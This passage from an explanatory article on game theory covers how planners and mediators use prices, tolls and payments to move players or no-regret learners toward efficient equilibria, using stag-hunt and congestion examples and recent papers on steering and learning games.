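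This last rule is called an integer game, and many economists consider it a trick. It rules out equilibria with widespread disagreement because anyone who dislikes the result could have named a higher number. But there is no highest number, so the players may have no best reply. The proof shows that the players can't be in equilibrium when they disagree this way, but not what they would do instead. Capping the numbers doesn't solve the problem, since it can create new equilibria in which players choose numbers at random and sometimes get a bad outcome. The hunters' guarantee is more convincing because it gives each hunter a definite reason to choose stag.

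In 1992, Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima avoided integer games by requiring the right outcome only with a probability very close to 1. Their approach splits one collective decision into many small ones and has players eliminate dominated choices step by step, so it relies on long chains of reasoning, as global games do. Halac and colleagues compare their own private contracts to this approach.

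### Prices for a population that adapts

In a series of papers from 2002 on, William Sandholm proposed a pricing scheme for people who only adjust to experience. The planner charges for each action an amount equal to the harm it currently does to others, and updates the prices as behaviour changes. Each person's gain from switching then equals the gain to society, so total welfare is a potential function for the game and rises under any process in which people tend to switch to better actions.

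Suppose drivers can take a long road, which always takes 60 minutes, or a short one, which takes 60x minutes if a share x of them use it. Without a toll, everyone ends up on the short road and spends 60 minutes driving. An extra driver on the short road delays the others by 60x minutes in total, so the toll should equal the value of 60x minutes. The roads are then equally attractive when half the drivers use each, and the average journey takes 45 minutes. To set the toll, the planner has to know how traffic affects travel time and how much money a minute of delay is worth, but not how much each driver likes either road.

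With congestion, welfare has a single peak, so the population reaches it from any starting point. In a coordination game, welfare may have several peaks. If a share p of a large population hunts stag, a hunter who switches to stag raises his partner's payoff by an average of 1 + 3p. Charging hare hunters this amount changes the advantage of stag from 3p − 2 to 6p − 1. This lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/6, the same as when learners share their rewards. However, if everyone starts by hunting hare, they will continue to do so.

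Sandholm's prices therefore make the hare equilibrium less stable without removing it. He later showed that if people choose by a noisy logit rule, the population under such prices spends most of its time at the efficient outcome in the long run, though it may take a long time to get there. Only hare hunters pay the charge, so nobody pays it once everyone hunts stag.

### Steering learners with payments

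A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by always taking the best single action, given what the others did. A no-regret learner's average regret per round approaches zero over time. Many learning rules have this property, but it doesn't determine which equilibrium the learners reach.

In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) ask whether a mediator can lead no-regret learners to a chosen equilibrium while the average payment per round shrinks to zero. If the landowner guarantees 3 to a lone stag hunter, stag is better than hare by 1 whatever the partner does, so a hunter's regret grows by 1 each time they choose hare. If each hunter's regret after 10,000 rounds is at most 100, neither has chosen hare more than 100 times. One hunter has therefore hunted stag alone in at most 200 rounds, and the landowner has paid at most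 600, or 0.06 per round.

For equilibria that aren't strict, Zhang and colleagues add a small bonus for playing the target action, which the mediator pays even when everyone cooperates. With a larger bonus, the players learn faster but the mediator pays more in each round. If regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds T, the best choice of bonus lets both the average payment and the share of wrong outcomes fall at a rate of T^(−1/4). Reducing the bound on either to a tenth therefore takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

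The total payment has to keep growing, however slowly. For any fixed budget, Zhang and colleagues describe no-regret learners who play the worse equilibrium in all but finitely many rounds. A temporary bonus can permanently move players to the better equilibrium if they respond to recent experience, as in the minimum-effort game, but no-regret learners don't necessarily respond that way.

The mediator must also know the payoffs and an upper limit on the learners' regret, and must see their actions. When players move in turn, the mediator may never see what a player would have done at a point the game did not reach. In that case, for any fixed limit on the payment per round, steering fails in some game with enough players. Steering is still possible if the limit rises with the number of rounds, T, but the average payment then falls only at a rate of T^(−1/8). To reach a mixed equilibrium,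 the mediator may also need to recommend actions to the players.

*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drops the earlier assumption that the mediator knows the payoffs. A principal chooses payments to make the learner as badly off as possible, while the learner tries to do as well as it can. Her best strategy is to cancel out the payoff differences between the learner's actions, so her average payments reveal those differences. The number of rounds needed is at most a polynomial in the number of action combinations, divided by the square of the permitted error. The principal can then steer the learners to the outcome that is best for her after subtracting payments. Sometimes that means paying them forever, because their behaviour is worth more to her than it costs.

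Two papers assume that players respond with an equilibrium each time the incentives change, and use those responses to learn the players' preferences. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) estimates players' costs in this way, and *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) uses small test changes in incentives to learn preferences while moving the equilibrium towards the social optimum. Assuming an equilibrium response is much stronger than assuming no regret, and it leaves out how players find an equilibrium.

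Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, keep the no-regret assumption and let the mediator see only what actually happens in each round, including in games with several moves. The mediator finds payoff differences by testing payments. For example, to learn how much a hunter loses by choosing stag when his partner chooses hare, she pays the partner to hunt hare and offers the hunter first 1 and then 3 to hunt stag. If he refuses the 1 and accepts the 3, his loss is between them, and she can test a narrower range. She uses two amounts each time because one might be too close to the true loss to produce a clear response.

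Once she has learned enough, she computes the best equilibrium for her own goal and steers the players there with recommendations and payments. Over T rounds, the shortfall from that equilibrium shrinks at a rate of about T^(−1/4), and the average payment at about T^(−1/8). She must still know the rules of the game and limits on the learners' regret. The learners must also treat each test separately, so that what they learned under one set of payments doesn't affect their behaviour under another. People and many learning programs would probably carry over some habits. Even if they didn't, reducing the bound on the average payment to a tenth would take about 100 million times as many rounds.
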